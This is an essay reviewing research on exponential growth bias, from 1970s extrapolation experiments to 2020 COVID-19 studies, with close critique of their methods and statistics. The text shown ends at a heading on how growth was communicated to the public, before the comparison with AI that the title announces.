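# Underestimating Exponential Growth: COVID-19 Decisions in 2020 and the Comparison with AI

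## Exponential growth and why people misjudge it

In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, whereas in linear growth it increases by the same amount. Money at compound interest grows exponentially, as do bacteria in a fresh dish and, for a while, the number of people carrying a new infectious disease. The two kinds of growth look much alike at the start and then diverge very fast. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that most people, when asked where an exponential series is heading, give answers that are far too low and often close to the linear one. Economists call this tendency exponential growth bias.

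The bias drew wide attention in 2020, when COVID-19 cases were doubling every few days in many countries and governments and the public were slow to react while the numbers were still small. One explanation is that they misjudged the growth. Others are that the counts arrived late, that the plans suited a different disease, or that officials saw what was coming but did not want to accept the consequences of acting. Some writers now argue that people are making the same mistake about artificial intelligence (AI). Judging either claim takes some arithmetic and some idea of how large the error was in laboratory studies before the pandemic.

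### Doubling times and growth rates

A quantity that starts at N0 and doubles every d days has, after t days, the size

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

The number d is the doubling time. If d is three days, 1,000 infections become 2,000 after three days, 4,000 after six and 128,000 after 21. News reports often gave a daily growth rate r instead, and each figure converts into the other:

r = 2^(1/d) − 1 and d = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

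In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) pair a growth rate of 26% a day with a doubling time of three days, and 9% a day with eight days. The first rate sounds about three times as bad as the second, but over three weeks it multiplies an epidemic by 128, compared with about six at 9% a day.

An epidemic grows like this because each case produces more cases, which produce more in their turn. In the simplest textbook model, the number of infectious people I changes each day by

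(β × s − γ) × I

where β is the number of people one case would infect per day if nobody were immune, s is the share of the population still susceptible, and γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. When a virus is new, s is close to 1. As long as people go on meeting each other as usual, β stays put as well. The whole bracket is then a constant, and the number of infectious people grows by a constant factor each day.

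Cases grow exponentially only while most people are susceptible and behaviour does not change. Immunity takes a long time to slow the growth. If each case infects 2.5 others at the outset, that figure is still about 2.4 once 5% of the population has had the disease, and it falls to one, where growth stops, only after 60% have had it. A change in behaviour can lower the figure within days. Either way, the curve eventually becomes an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Schonger and Sele note in a footnote that most or all exponential processes run up against some limit, and that a logistic model (the standard formula for an S-curve) may fit better over the long run.

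Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, cite studies that found exponential spread early in the COVID-19 pandemic and near-exponential spread of Ebola in districts of Liberia and Sierra Leone. They say only that the initial stages of an epidemic "often" follow an exponential function. Extending the curve for months will overestimate the spread as badly as a linear forecast underestimates it.

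### What ten deaths imply

Counts of cases and deaths trail infections because people fall ill some days after infection, get tested later, and, in some cases, die later still. This delay is called the reporting lag. During fast exponential growth, even a short lag leaves many infections out of the counts.

Suppose a new disease kills 1% of the people it infects, three weeks after infection, and infections double every three days. If ten people have died so far, about 1,000 had been infected by three weeks ago. If growth has gone unchecked, infections have since doubled seven times, a 128-fold increase, so about 128,000 people have now been infected. About 1,270 more of them will die even if transmission stops today.

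The three weeks and the 1% are round assumptions. The doubling time has better support: Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, cite an estimate that COVID-19 cases doubled every three days. The answer depends heavily on all three numbers. With a doubling time of five days, the present total would be about 18,000, and with a lag of four weeks, it would be about 645,000. The calculation gives only an order of magnitude, but that is still much more informative than the figure of ten. By the same arithmetic, waiting a week multiplies the epidemic about fivefold, which underlies later estimates of the harm caused by late lockdowns.

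Two different mistakes can make ten deaths look harmless. One is to project exponential growth in a straight line. An official who knew three weeks ago that 1,000 people had caught the virus, and that the total was rising by 26% a day, might have added 260 infections for each day and expected about 6,500 by today, when the true figure is 128,000. The other is to assume that today's deaths reflect today's infections. An official who makes this mistake might infer 1,000 infections from today's ten deaths, correctly double them every three days, and expect 128,000 in three weeks, when that many people have already been infected.

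The error from projecting growth in a straight line increases with every day projected, and a calculator or a good explanation could correct it. The error from forgetting that the data are old stays fixed at 21 days, and more mathematics will not help. Correcting it takes fresher data or remembering the lag. Case counts would shorten the delay, though they leave out everyone who never took a test. An official who makes both mistakes starts from an outdated figure of 1,000 and draws a straight line from there, while the real epidemic is heading into the millions.

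Both officials look equally slow from outside. To tell them apart, we need evidence of what they believed at the time, such as the doubling time they were using, the forecast they had, and the date they thought the figures referred to. A late decision alone is not evidence of exponential growth bias. It does not even show that anyone misjudged anything, since an official with a perfect forecast may still delay an unpopular order.

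### The experiments of the 1970s

Stories about people underestimating exponential growth are much older than the experiments on it. In the best known, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and so on, doubling on each square up to the sixty-fourth. The king agrees, then finds that he owes more than 18 quintillion grains.

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) reported what economists usually treat as the first experiment on the subject. Participants saw an invented pollution index with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974, and had to estimate by intuition what it would be in 1979 if nothing intervened. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the answer is about 22,000. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less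 than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

Wagenaar and Sagaria also fitted a formula to the answers. People answered as if they were multiplying by a constant factor each year, which is correct, but their factor was much too small. If the true yearly factor is e^b, they used roughly e^(βb). *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 follow-up by Wagenaar and Timmers, reports that β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, a β of 0.2 means multiplying by 1.22 a year instead of 2.7, which takes 148 to only about 400 after five years. In an epidemic, the same β would make a doubling time of three days look like fifteen.

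The participants' low estimates in the 1975 task may have been partly sensible. The "correct" answer assumes that pollution will keep multiplying for another five years, but the five numbers they saw don't guarantee that, and most things that grow quickly do level off. This defense is much weaker for the later studies that stated the rate of growth outright.

Wagenaar and his colleagues then looked for ways of presenting growth that would help people judge it. The 1978 paper found that giving people more observations did not help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar showed people decreasing functions instead of increasing ones, as one might report land per person instead of people per square kilometre. This reduced the error considerably, with both numbers and graphs, and about a quarter of those who worked from numbers got the answer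 right. Timmers and Wagenaar concluded that descending series are much easier to extrapolate.

Another possibility was that people would judge growth better by watching it than by reading numbers or graphs. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this in *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), three experiments that presented growth as duckweed spreading over a pond. This growth is hard to judge because most of it happens near the end. In an old riddle, a plant that doubles daily covers a pond on day 30, but only half of it on day 29 and about 3% on day 25. Participants still underestimated the duckweed's growth. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues list direct, non-numerical presentation among the attempts that failed to weaken the bias.

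### From pollution indices to household debt

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) introduced the term "exponential growth bias" to economics. Berg and colleagues quote their definition as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked households a question about interest rates in 1977 and 1983, and Stango and Zinman used the size of each person's error as a measure of bias. People with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to income, held less of their wealth in stocks, and had lower net worth. These are correlations based on a single question, with no payment for accuracy, and people who misjudge interest rates may differ in many other ways.

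Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, supplied a more exact account. They imagine a saver who believes that the interest on an asset goes into two places. A share α of it stays in the account and earns further interest. The rest goes under the mattress and earns nothing. After T periods at an interest rate i, a starting sum P then seems to be worth

P × [(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T]

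With α = 1 this is correct compounding, and with α = 0 it is a straight line. One dollar at 9% for ten periods grows to $2.37, but a person with α = 0 expects $1.90. Everyone else lies in between, so α places each person on a scale from linear to exponential.

To measure α, the study asked a representative sample of Americans quiz-like financial questions online and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use any tool they liked, including a calculator or a friend. About a third had an α of 0, the median was 0.53, and 96% were below 1.

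The questions were about money, so applying these values to an epidemic only gives a rough sense of scale. The table starts from 1,000 infections growing by 26% a day.

| Days ahead | Correct (α = 1) | Median respondent (α = 0.53) | Straight line (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5,000 | 3,300 | 2,800 |
| 14 | 25,000 | 7,800 | 4,600 |
| 21 | 128,000 | 17,600 | 6,500 |

After a week, the median respondent's figure is about two-thirds of the true value, an error people might not notice in real data. After three weeks, it is about a seventh.

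The 1975 formula and this one place the error in different steps. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants seemed to take too small a growth factor from the numbers and then apply it consistently. Levy and Tasoff's participants were told the interest rate and still made mistakes in compounding it. Someone watching case counts in a newspaper has to both estimate the growth factor and compound it, while a minister whose advisers have told him the doubling time only has to do the compounding.

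### Payment, tools and training

People still misjudged exponential growth when money was at stake, though incentives sometimes eliminate other laboratory errors. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016), 96 students in California answered 32 questions about growing assets without calculators. They could earn up to $25 for one question that a computer picked at random. The payment fell with the square of the error and reached zero for any answer at or below half the correct one. Under that rule, nine in ten of the 1975 participants would have earned nothing. On average, the students' α was 0.65, and those who worked without help earned $11.33.

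The students also did not know how badly they were doing. The correct answer would have been worth about $13.67 to the average student, but the average offer for it was $5.70. By the study's measure, 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students were the most overconfident. Giving some of them a spreadsheet produced no significant improvement. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, likewise found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was barely related to how much it helped them. Overconfidence makes the error harder to correct outside the laboratory, because a person who feels sure of a straight-line guess has no reason to ask a modeller.

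The evidence on mathematical training is mixed. Wagenaar and Sagaria found no effect of mathematical sophistication, and in the American sample α was unrelated to education. But when Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots for *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, those who knew more mathematics underestimated exponential growth less. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues compared computer science students with foreign language students on graphs of invented COVID-19 cases. The groups did equally well at first, but the computer science students gained more from a short lesson. Training probably reduces the error somewhat, and more when someone has just pointed it out, but does not eliminate it.

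Nearly all the studies before 2020 used questions about savings, invented indices or duckweed, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Lammers, Crusius and Gast used a real epidemic in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. In March 2020, they asked Americans to estimate the current week's case counts.

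## American estimates of case growth in March 2020

Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three studies in the second half of March 2020, while American case counts were climbing steeply. *Coronavirus Perceptions and Economic Anxiety*, by Fetzer, Hensel and colleagues, reports 176 confirmed cases in the United States on 5 March and 4,576 on 16 March, a doubling time of about 2.3 days. By the end of the month the count had reached about 200,000. Part of the rise may reflect wider testing.

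The participants were Americans who did the studies for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each person could take part in only one study. Some of the results are hard to weigh because the article doesn't give the number of participants and instead refers readers to a data archive. For support for distancing measures, it reports only P values. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference exists. A small P value can come from a large effect or a large sample, and readers can't tell which without knowing the sample size.

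### Guessing the week's counts

In Study 1, participants guessed the total number of American coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days, Tuesday 17 March to Saturday 21 March. Lammers and colleagues compared the guesses with the counts on Worldometer, a website that collects national statistics. On average, participants guessed too high for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday and too low for Friday and Saturday. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

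Lammers and colleagues say that the average guesses were, for practical purposes, linear. Their statistical test splits the guesses into a straight-line part and a curved part, and the straight-line part was far larger. This is weak evidence, because an exponential curve barely bends over five days. If cases double every three days, a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in five daily counts, so someone who knew every figure exactly would also have looked like a linear thinker on this test. The comparison with the real counts is much better evidence. The guesses rose too slowly and curved too little.

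Even so, the errors don't look like those of someone projecting a straight line. A person who knew the counts for Tuesday and Wednesday and added the same number each day would have been right on those two days and too low from Thursday on. The participants' estimates started too high. One would expect that from people who remembered a single figure from the news, perhaps a day or two old, and guessed above and below it. Such people might understand compounding but not know how fast the count had been rising.

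Study 1's results therefore reflect both how closely people had followed the news and how well they grasp exponential growth. Fetzer and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans on 5 and 16 March and concluded that people's mental models of how an infectious disease spreads understate nonlinear growth. This finding should depend less on remembering the latest case count, so it gives some reason to think that people's grasp of exponential growth was poor as well.

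### Conservatives and liberals

Study 1 also measured political ideology on a scale from liberal to conservative. More conservative participants underestimated growth more, and their guesses curved less. Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance (P values below 0.0001 for overall rise and 0.006 for curvature). Lammers and colleagues had set out to test Republican supporters, but the scale measured ideology rather than party.

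Their explanation is that conservatives followed President Trump, who had emphasized how few cases the country had. They treat his remarks as a striking example of exponential growth bias. But what he said at a press conference may differ from what he believed, and the study did not ask participants whether they had heard him.

The guesses for the early part of the week fit this explanation poorly. If conservatives had absorbed the message that there were few cases, they should have guessed lower than liberals throughout, but they guessed higher for Tuesday to Thursday. Lammers and colleagues point this out and conclude that conservatives underestimated the exponential growth of the problem, not its size as such. Another possibility is that conservatives had paid less attention to the daily counts and so gave similar figures for every day. Where people lived could matter too, since the virus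 reached some parts of the country much later than others. The data in the article can't separate these explanations.

### A three-sentence warning

Study 2 added an experiment. Participants again guessed past counts, this time for 17 to 23 March, but a random half first read a short warning that many people wrongly think cases rise at a steady pace, and that in the United States the number of patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". The others went straight to the guesses. Everyone then answered questions about distancing measures.

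The warning changed the estimates (P = 0.003), mostly by making them curve upwards more (P = 0.001). The difference in the overall steepness of the rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.104). People who had read the warning still gave estimates below the real curve. They also expressed more support for distancing than the control group (P = 0.019).

Three sentences reduced exponential growth bias, which is surprising because earlier researchers had found it very hard to shift. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were readier to take in the idea because the virus threatened them personally and they heard about it constantly. They cite a 1983 study by Gideon Keren, which they read as evidence that Israelis who had lived through very high inflation were more open to help with exponential growth.

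The improvement may have had as much to do with better arithmetic as with a better understanding of epidemics. The warning gave the growth rate as a doubling time, and Schonger and Sele found the bias much smaller when they stated growth that way. Participants in the 1970s experiments had to calculate the rate from a list of numbers. Anyone who read the warning and remembered one recent count could work out the rest of the week by halving and doubling.

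The effect on support for distancing is harder to interpret. A paragraph saying that many people underestimate the virus also hints at the researchers' views, so some participants may have guessed that they were expected to take the epidemic seriously and answered accordingly. A control group that read an equally grave message without any mention of growth would have helped to rule out this demand effect, but the control group in Study 2 read nothing.

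### Forecasting in three-day steps

Study 3 dealt with some of these problems by giving all participants the same facts, so nobody had to remember the news. They read how many cases there currently were and that the number was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. The only difference between the two groups was that one first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, while the other gave only the final estimate.

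If cases double every three days, they double five times in fifteen days, a 32-fold increase. Starting from 50,000 cases, roughly the American count on 25 March, that gives 1.6 million. A straight-line estimate, which repeats the previous three days' rise of 25,000 every three days, gives 175,000.

| Days ahead | Doubling every three days | Adding 25,000 every three days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
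| 3 | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 6 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 9 | 400,000 | 125,000 |
| 12 | 800,000 | 150,000 |
| 15 | 1,600,000 | 175,000 |

The group that worked in steps gave final estimates 2.73 times as high as those of the group that answered at once (P < 0.0001). It also supported distancing measures and a lockdown more strongly (P = 0.024).

The 173% is the difference between the two groups' estimates, not how far either group was from the right answer. If the group working in steps had averaged the correct 32 times the starting count, the others would have averaged about 12 times. That is much too low but well above the 3.5 times that a straight line gives, so their estimates would fall between linear and exponential, as most people's did in Levy and Tasoff's questions about savings.

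The answer of 1.6 million, 32 times the starting count, was wrong as a forecast. The United States did not pass a million confirmed cases until late April. A participant who expected people to start staying at home would have been right to answer lower. This casts doubt on the measured size of the errors, but it doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since the steps gave nobody new information about how Americans would behave.

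Of the three studies, Study 3 gives the best evidence that people misjudge growth itself, because participants who knew the doubling time still gave far lower answers than those whom the researchers had walked through the doublings. None of the studies tested whether people forget the reporting lag, the other mistake that made small counts look harmless. The questions were about known cases, so a participant could have answered them all correctly without knowing how many infections the counts had missed.

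Lammers and colleagues also used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to test whether the higher estimates accounted for the higher support, and found that they did (P = 0.011). This evidence is weaker than the comparison between groups because the researchers randomly assigned some people to work in steps but could not randomly assign their estimates. Someone already afraid of the virus might give a higher estimate and also favour a lockdown, and the analysis would then find a link even if neither caused the other.

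### German students in November 2020

Eight months later, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, tried a version of Study 3 on German students in introductory political science courses. They chose this group because they thought the bias should be hard to find there, since most of the students had recently studied exponential functions at school and German politicians and journalists had been warning about exponential growth since the spring. They acknowledge that they did not test these assumptions.

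The researchers told the students that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and about 50,000 on 25 March. The students then estimated the number for 9 April without a calculator. The table above shows this calculation. The researchers advised half of the students to double the number every three days and gave them space to write down the intermediate figures. Of the 128 students who took part, 124 gave usable answers, 61 with this help and 63 without it.

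The students who received help gave average estimates 142% higher than the others, close to the American result. Jäckle and Ettensperger conclude that the bias was about as strong as in the American sample, despite the students' education and months of news about exponential growth. The comparison isn't exact because the American control group had read that cases were doubling every three days, while the German control group had to infer this from two figures. The help for the German students therefore combined a method with a hint that the growth was exponential. Jäckle and Ettensperger think the hint mattered little, since by then nearly everyone had heard that the virus spread exponentially, but they recommend that later studies test the two separately.

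The students then rated their approval of four policies from 1 to 10. Those who had received the help rated limits on social contact about 0.8 points higher, after adjustment for political views, sex, trust in other people and other characteristics. This was the largest standardised effect in the model, larger than that of political ideology, although students further to the left also rated the limits higher. Students who had received the help also gave higher ratings to closing restaurants, compulsory masks and partly remote schooling, but these differences were not statistically significant.

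A significant result on one of four ratings is weaker evidence than a significant result on the only rating tested. If the help had no effect on any of the four ratings, and the ratings were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one P value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. Jäckle and Ettensperger compared the ratings of contact limits with two different tests, which gave P values of 0.037 and 0.013. Neither is below 0.0125, though 0.013 is very close. With about 60 students in each group, however, the study could easily have missed real effects on the other policies.

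Jäckle and Ettensperger suggest that everyone can see how limiting contact slows a virus, that the benefit of closing restaurants is less obvious, and that most people had already accepted masks. They may be right about masks, but their explanation is less convincing for restaurants, because closing them also limits contact.

They also reanalysed the data from Study 3 and found that many of the Americans had given enormous figures at the first step, where the answer was twice the current count. The German estimates spread out gradually over the steps, as one would expect. Jäckle and Ettensperger suspect that 10–15% of the American respondents had not read the questions properly or had answered at random. Random answers push the average up, because a guess can be millions too high but can't fall much below the current count.

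The strange answers probably don't undermine the main comparison. If careless respondents were equally common in both groups, they would have added about the same amount to both averages and made the percentage gap look smaller. A similar gap also appeared in the German sample, which had no such answers. The mediation analysis is more vulnerable because it depends on each person's own estimate.

### How firm the effect on support is

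The studies give good evidence that people underestimated the growth of the epidemic and that simple help raised their estimates. The evidence that the help also changed their views on policy is weaker. The three P values, 0.019 and 0.024 in the United States and 0.037 in Germany, are fairly close to the significance threshold, and researchers often fail to reproduce such results.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024) reports that 11 of 16 claims from such preprints replicated when tested with new data. Including 19 more claims tested with existing data lowered the success rate from 69% to 57%. A forecast based only on the original result's P value correctly predicted 71% of the 35 outcomes. The project did not test the work of Lammers and colleagues, so these rates are only a rough guide to whether their findings would replicate.

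Inattentive respondents may have made the effect on support look smaller than it was. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021) repeated 12 pre-pandemic experiments on samples of Americans between March and July 2020. The effects were generally in the same direction and still significant, but somewhat smaller, and more respondents than usual seemed to be inattentive. Careless answers on a rating scale mostly reduce the measured difference between groups, unlike careless answers to an open question about case numbers.

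Berg and colleagues planned a review of the research on exponential growth bias and infectious disease. Their searches in January 2022 found 365 separate records, and after reading 50 papers in full they kept 11 or 12 studies (their protocol gives both numbers). They considered the studies too varied to combine into a single estimate, so they planned to summarise them in prose. They expected to submit the review in June 2023 but do not appear to have published it. As of September 2026, the journal's page for the protocol had no link to it. The protocol lists themes, including the effects of the bias and ways to reduce it, but no findings on either.

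Berg and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed studies in English, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. Even the finished review might well have missed any experiments in which a warning like the one in Study 2 did not change support. Teichman and Zamir survey the research on the bias more broadly, including its role in the pandemic, but they wrote for lawyers and did not conduct a systematic search.

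There was also a limit to how much a better sense of growth could have changed public opinion. In late March, according to a Morning Consult and Politico poll that Lammers and colleagues cite, one in four Americans opposed distancing measures and nearly three in four voters supported a national quarantine. The same month, the average participant in Study 1 underestimated the growth in cases by almost half. Most people evidently did not need an accurate estimate to support strong measures. They may have seen the news from Italy, trusted health officials, or been frightened. Misjudged growth could still help explain why a quarter of Americans opposed distancing, and it could explain why support did not come earlier, but all three studies took place after the country had begun to react.

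Support for a lockdown is also only an attitude. People can rate a lockdown higher in an online survey without risking the wages they could lose by staying at home.

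## Whether misjudging growth changed what people did

Three surveys from 2020 measured exponential growth bias and distancing in the same people. In two of them, people who misjudged growth distanced less. The third found no consistent link with behaviour and concluded that worry mattered much more. The positive results are weak and the null result has an exception, so the surveys disagree less than they seem to.

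### Forecasts from real case counts

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, recruited 334 people in 43 countries through Mechanical Turk in March 2020. In each of four tasks, participants saw three weekly case totals from a real but unnamed country and predicted the next two. The totals came from Germany, the United States, France and Spain, and nobody was given their own country's. On two randomly chosen tasks, participants earned an extra 25 cents for a prediction within 5% of the true figure. Because they were shown the counts, their errors can't come from having missed the news, as some of the errors in the first study by Lammers and colleagues may have.

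The researchers scored each prediction by how much of the growth it missed, on a logarithmic scale:

bias = (ln N − ln P) / (ln N − ln N3)

Here N is the true count, P is the prediction and N3 is the last count the participant saw. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no new cases scores 1. The median bias was 0.42 for predictions one week ahead and 0.46 for two weeks ahead. The errors look worse in plain counts. A person with a bias of 0.42 expects cases to rise less than fourfold when they will rise tenfold. For the early stretches of the four epidemics, the true totals averaged 1,540 in the first predicted week and 9,189 in the second, while the median predictions were 521 and 1,081.

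Participants expected growth to accelerate, but they underestimated by how much. In the early periods, they typically expected the second week's rise to be about twice the first week's, but it was nearly six times as large.

Banerjee and colleagues measured behaviour by asking participants how well seven statements described their past week. The statements covered avoiding gatherings, keeping a metre away from people, avoiding handshakes, staying at home, wearing a mask, using sanitiser and washing hands. They combined the answers into an index of compliance. They built a second index from questions about how acceptable it was for other people to go to weddings, work or shopping malls, and a third from questions about the government's performance.

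People with more bias reported less compliance, but the link was weak. In the regression tables of Banerjee and colleagues' preprint, average bias on the paid tasks accounts for less than 1% of the variation in compliance. After adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics, the predicted compliance score is 0.38 lower for someone who expected no growth at all than for someone who forecast perfectly, on an index with a standard deviation of 1.68. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, and without the adjustment it is not significant even at that level.

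The single index also combines behaviors that varied with bias in opposite directions. People with more bias stayed at home less and took less care to avoid contact and gatherings, but they wore masks more. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this is because people who went out more had more need of a mask.

The bias was more clearly associated with opinions. Participants with more bias found it more acceptable for others to go out and were more satisfied with their government's response. Someone who expects few cases may well see little wrong with a mild response. Alternatively, people who trusted their government may have underestimated the epidemic because of its reassurances.

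The researchers randomized only whether participants saw the past counts as numbers or as a graph. Seeing numbers instead of a graph lowered the median bias from about 0.48 to 0.37. But the compliance questions were about the week before the survey, so the format could not have affected the answers. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and say their study can't show whether a better forecast makes people more careful.

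### Days outside the home

Nikolov, Pape and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior*, surveyed 901 people in seven American states between May and July 2020. The survey was part of a randomised experiment on giving people information, but the paper reports correlations rather than the experiment's results, so it can't show who responds to a correction. Most of the sample were women, and the average household income was about $116,000.

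Participants answered five calculation questions, three about bank accounts and two about the spread of a disease, and could use a calculator. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong and combined the marks into an index of exponential growth bias. The index is closer to a test score than to a measure of bias, because it counts overestimates and underestimates alike as wrong answers.

The distancing questions were more concrete than in most surveys. They included how many days in the past week participants had left home, whether they had kept six feet away from others, and whether they went out for reasons such as boredom. People who did worse on the growth questions distanced less overall, even after adjusting for income, education, attitude to risk and scores on a short intelligence test. The link was clearest for the number of days out of the house. The estimates for the other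 measures were too imprecise to conclude much.

Demographic differences mattered more. White participants, Republicans and people with higher incomes distanced less, and married people distanced more. Some differences don't fit the idea that people are careful because they understand growth. Higher earners did better on the growth questions but distanced less, and women did worse but wore masks more.

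Nikolov and colleagues also found less mask-wearing among people who misjudged how deadly the virus was, but their measure of misjudgment is doubtful. They asked how many of 1,000 infected people in the county would die, and compared the answer with deaths as a share of diagnosed cases, which averaged 6%. The median guess was 3%, and they counted two-thirds of the sample as underestimating the risk. But many infected people were never diagnosed, so the death rate among everyone infected was far below 6%. Many of the people counted as underestimating the risk probably overestimated it.

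### A survey that found no consistent link

Podkul, DeLuca and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States in April and May 2020. They measured understanding of exponential growth with one multiple-choice question about flu spreading in a city of a million. One person infects two others on the first day, and after that each infected person infects two more per day. Respondents had to choose how long it would take for everyone to be infected.

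The researchers counted "three weeks" as correct. That is right if each person infects two others and then stops, because new infections then double daily and the total passes a million after about 19 days. On a literal reading, however, every infected person keeps infecting two more each day, so the total triples daily and passes a million in 13 days, which makes "two weeks" the better answer. Few people chose either. The most common answer in Chile, China and the United States was two months.

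In Chile, China and Italy, participants then gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that they would wear a mask, avoid crowds, keep children home from school and avoid hospitals without being ordered to by the authorities. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they felt "horrified" because of COVID-19. The table gives the results for avoiding crowds, with differences in points on the 0–100 scale, adjusted for other characteristics.

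| Country | People surveyed | Chose "three weeks" | "Three weeks" compared with "two months" | More horrified than the country's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 991 | 14% | +2.3 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) |
| China | 1,500 | 17.5% | −2.9 | +2.3 |
| Italy | 775 | 22.1% | +1.5 (not significant) | +6.0 |
| United States | 3,614 | 13.3% | not asked | not asked |

The results were similar for the other three precautions. In Chile and Italy, people who chose "three weeks" were no more careful than people who chose "two months". In China, the "three weeks" group was less careful on all four precautions. People who chose "two weeks" were not consistently more careful either, so the ambiguous wording doesn't explain the null result.

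Horrified people were clearly more careful in Italy, where they rated their chance of wearing a mask 11 points higher. In China they were more careful about everything except masks. In Chile, being horrified made no detectable difference. Podkul and colleagues say in their abstract that worry or fear is a much stronger predictor than understanding, but this was true only in Italy and China.

These surveys could have missed a moderate effect. The Italian analysis included 649 people, and its margin of error for the correct answer was about six points for crowds and almost eight for masks. In Chile, people put their chance of wearing a mask at 92 on average and of avoiding crowds at 90, so a better understanding of growth could not have raised either figure much.

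The Chinese result may reflect how little the virus was spreading there. During the survey, China had almost no new cases, and its cumulative count rose by about 0.1%. People who understood exponential growth could see that the epidemic wasn't growing, and might reasonably have seen less need to avoid crowds or hospitals.

The exception was the United States survey, which asked about policy instead of behaviour. The odds of worrying more that restrictions would end too soon than too late were about twice as high among people who chose "three weeks" as among those who chose "two months". People who chose "three weeks" were also more likely to support stay-at-home orders, though that difference was significant only at the 10% level. Worry about catching the virus had a larger effect on both answers. Understanding growth was not clearly linked to worrying about infection, so the two seem to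 have been largely separate reasons for caution.

### Why the results differ

All three surveys relied on people's own accounts, which can be badly wrong. Allen, Mahumane and colleagues (2023) studied distancing in Mozambique. When they considered people's specific actions and what others reported about them, instead of relying on a general question, the share who counted as distancing fell to 8%, roughly a tenth of what it had been. Random exaggeration would make a real link between growth bias and behavior look weaker than it is. The link would look stronger than it is if the people who follow the news most closely both predict cases better and know which answers sound responsible.

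None of the three surveys changed the understanding of randomly chosen people and then tracked their behaviour. A person who forecasts cases well may also have more education, a job that allows working from home, or more interest in the epidemic, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured. Lammers and colleagues and Jäckle and Ettensperger assigned their corrections at random, but then asked only for opinions. In a follow-up, *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar (2020) also tested corrections in a randomised experiment, but the outcomes they linked to the bias were optimism about the economy and investment in a risky asset. Allen and colleagues ran an experiment on distancing itself, but they corrected beliefs about how many neighbours supported it, and the average effect was small.

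Legal orders also make it harder to tell whether misjudging growth changed what people did. Some participants in the March survey lived under a lockdown and others under hardly any rules, so a report of staying at home might reflect good judgement or a legal order. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted for each country's case count but not for its laws. This could hide a real link, because people in countries with at least 1,000 cases had a median bias of about 0.57, compared with 0.35 in countries with fewer than 100, and the hardest-hit countries were also the most likely to have ordered people indoors. Podkul and colleagues avoided the problem by asking what people would do without an order, but this measured intentions in an imagined situation.

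Fear may also lead people to stay at home, for example after seeing pictures of an overwhelmed hospital, even if they have no idea of the doubling time. The evidence for this is also a correlation, and the effect could run the other way, because people who have already stopped seeing their friends have a reason to tell a survey, and themselves, that the danger is horrifying. Nikolov and colleagues followed a panel for three weeks and found six characteristics that predicted a change in distancing. Daily fear of infection was one of them, and growth bias was not. Podkul and colleagues recommend emotional messages over lessons in growth, but they tested neither.

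### How much a better forecast could have changed

If the whole link in the March survey were causal, a campaign that completely removed the median person's bias would have raised compliance by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect could be several times larger, because a few predictions and a short questionnaire are crude measures, but it could also be zero. Showing people numbers instead of a graph removed only about a quarter of the bias. The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that people kept meeting each other in 2020 mainly because they misjudged the growth.

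Growth bias is more firmly linked to what people thought others should do. The link appears in the American policy questions, in the judgements about other people's weddings and shopping trips, and in the experiments on support for distancing. This makes some sense, because a person who only wants to avoid catching the virus this week needs to know how many people nearby are infectious now, while the growth rate matters much more for deciding whether to close a whole city that still has few cases. If the bias slowed the response in 2020, it may have done so mostly by weakening early public support for government measures, but none of these studies tested whether public opinion affected a government's decision.

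## Growth rates, doubling times and graphs as ways of telling the public

If misjudging growth weakened early support for government measures, the way officials and journalists described the epidemic may have eased or worsened the problem. They could say that cases were growing by 26% a day or doubling every three days, and they could draw the same figures as a steep curve or a gentle line. In the spring of 2020, several groups of researchers tested whether these choices mattered.

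### One epidemic, four questions

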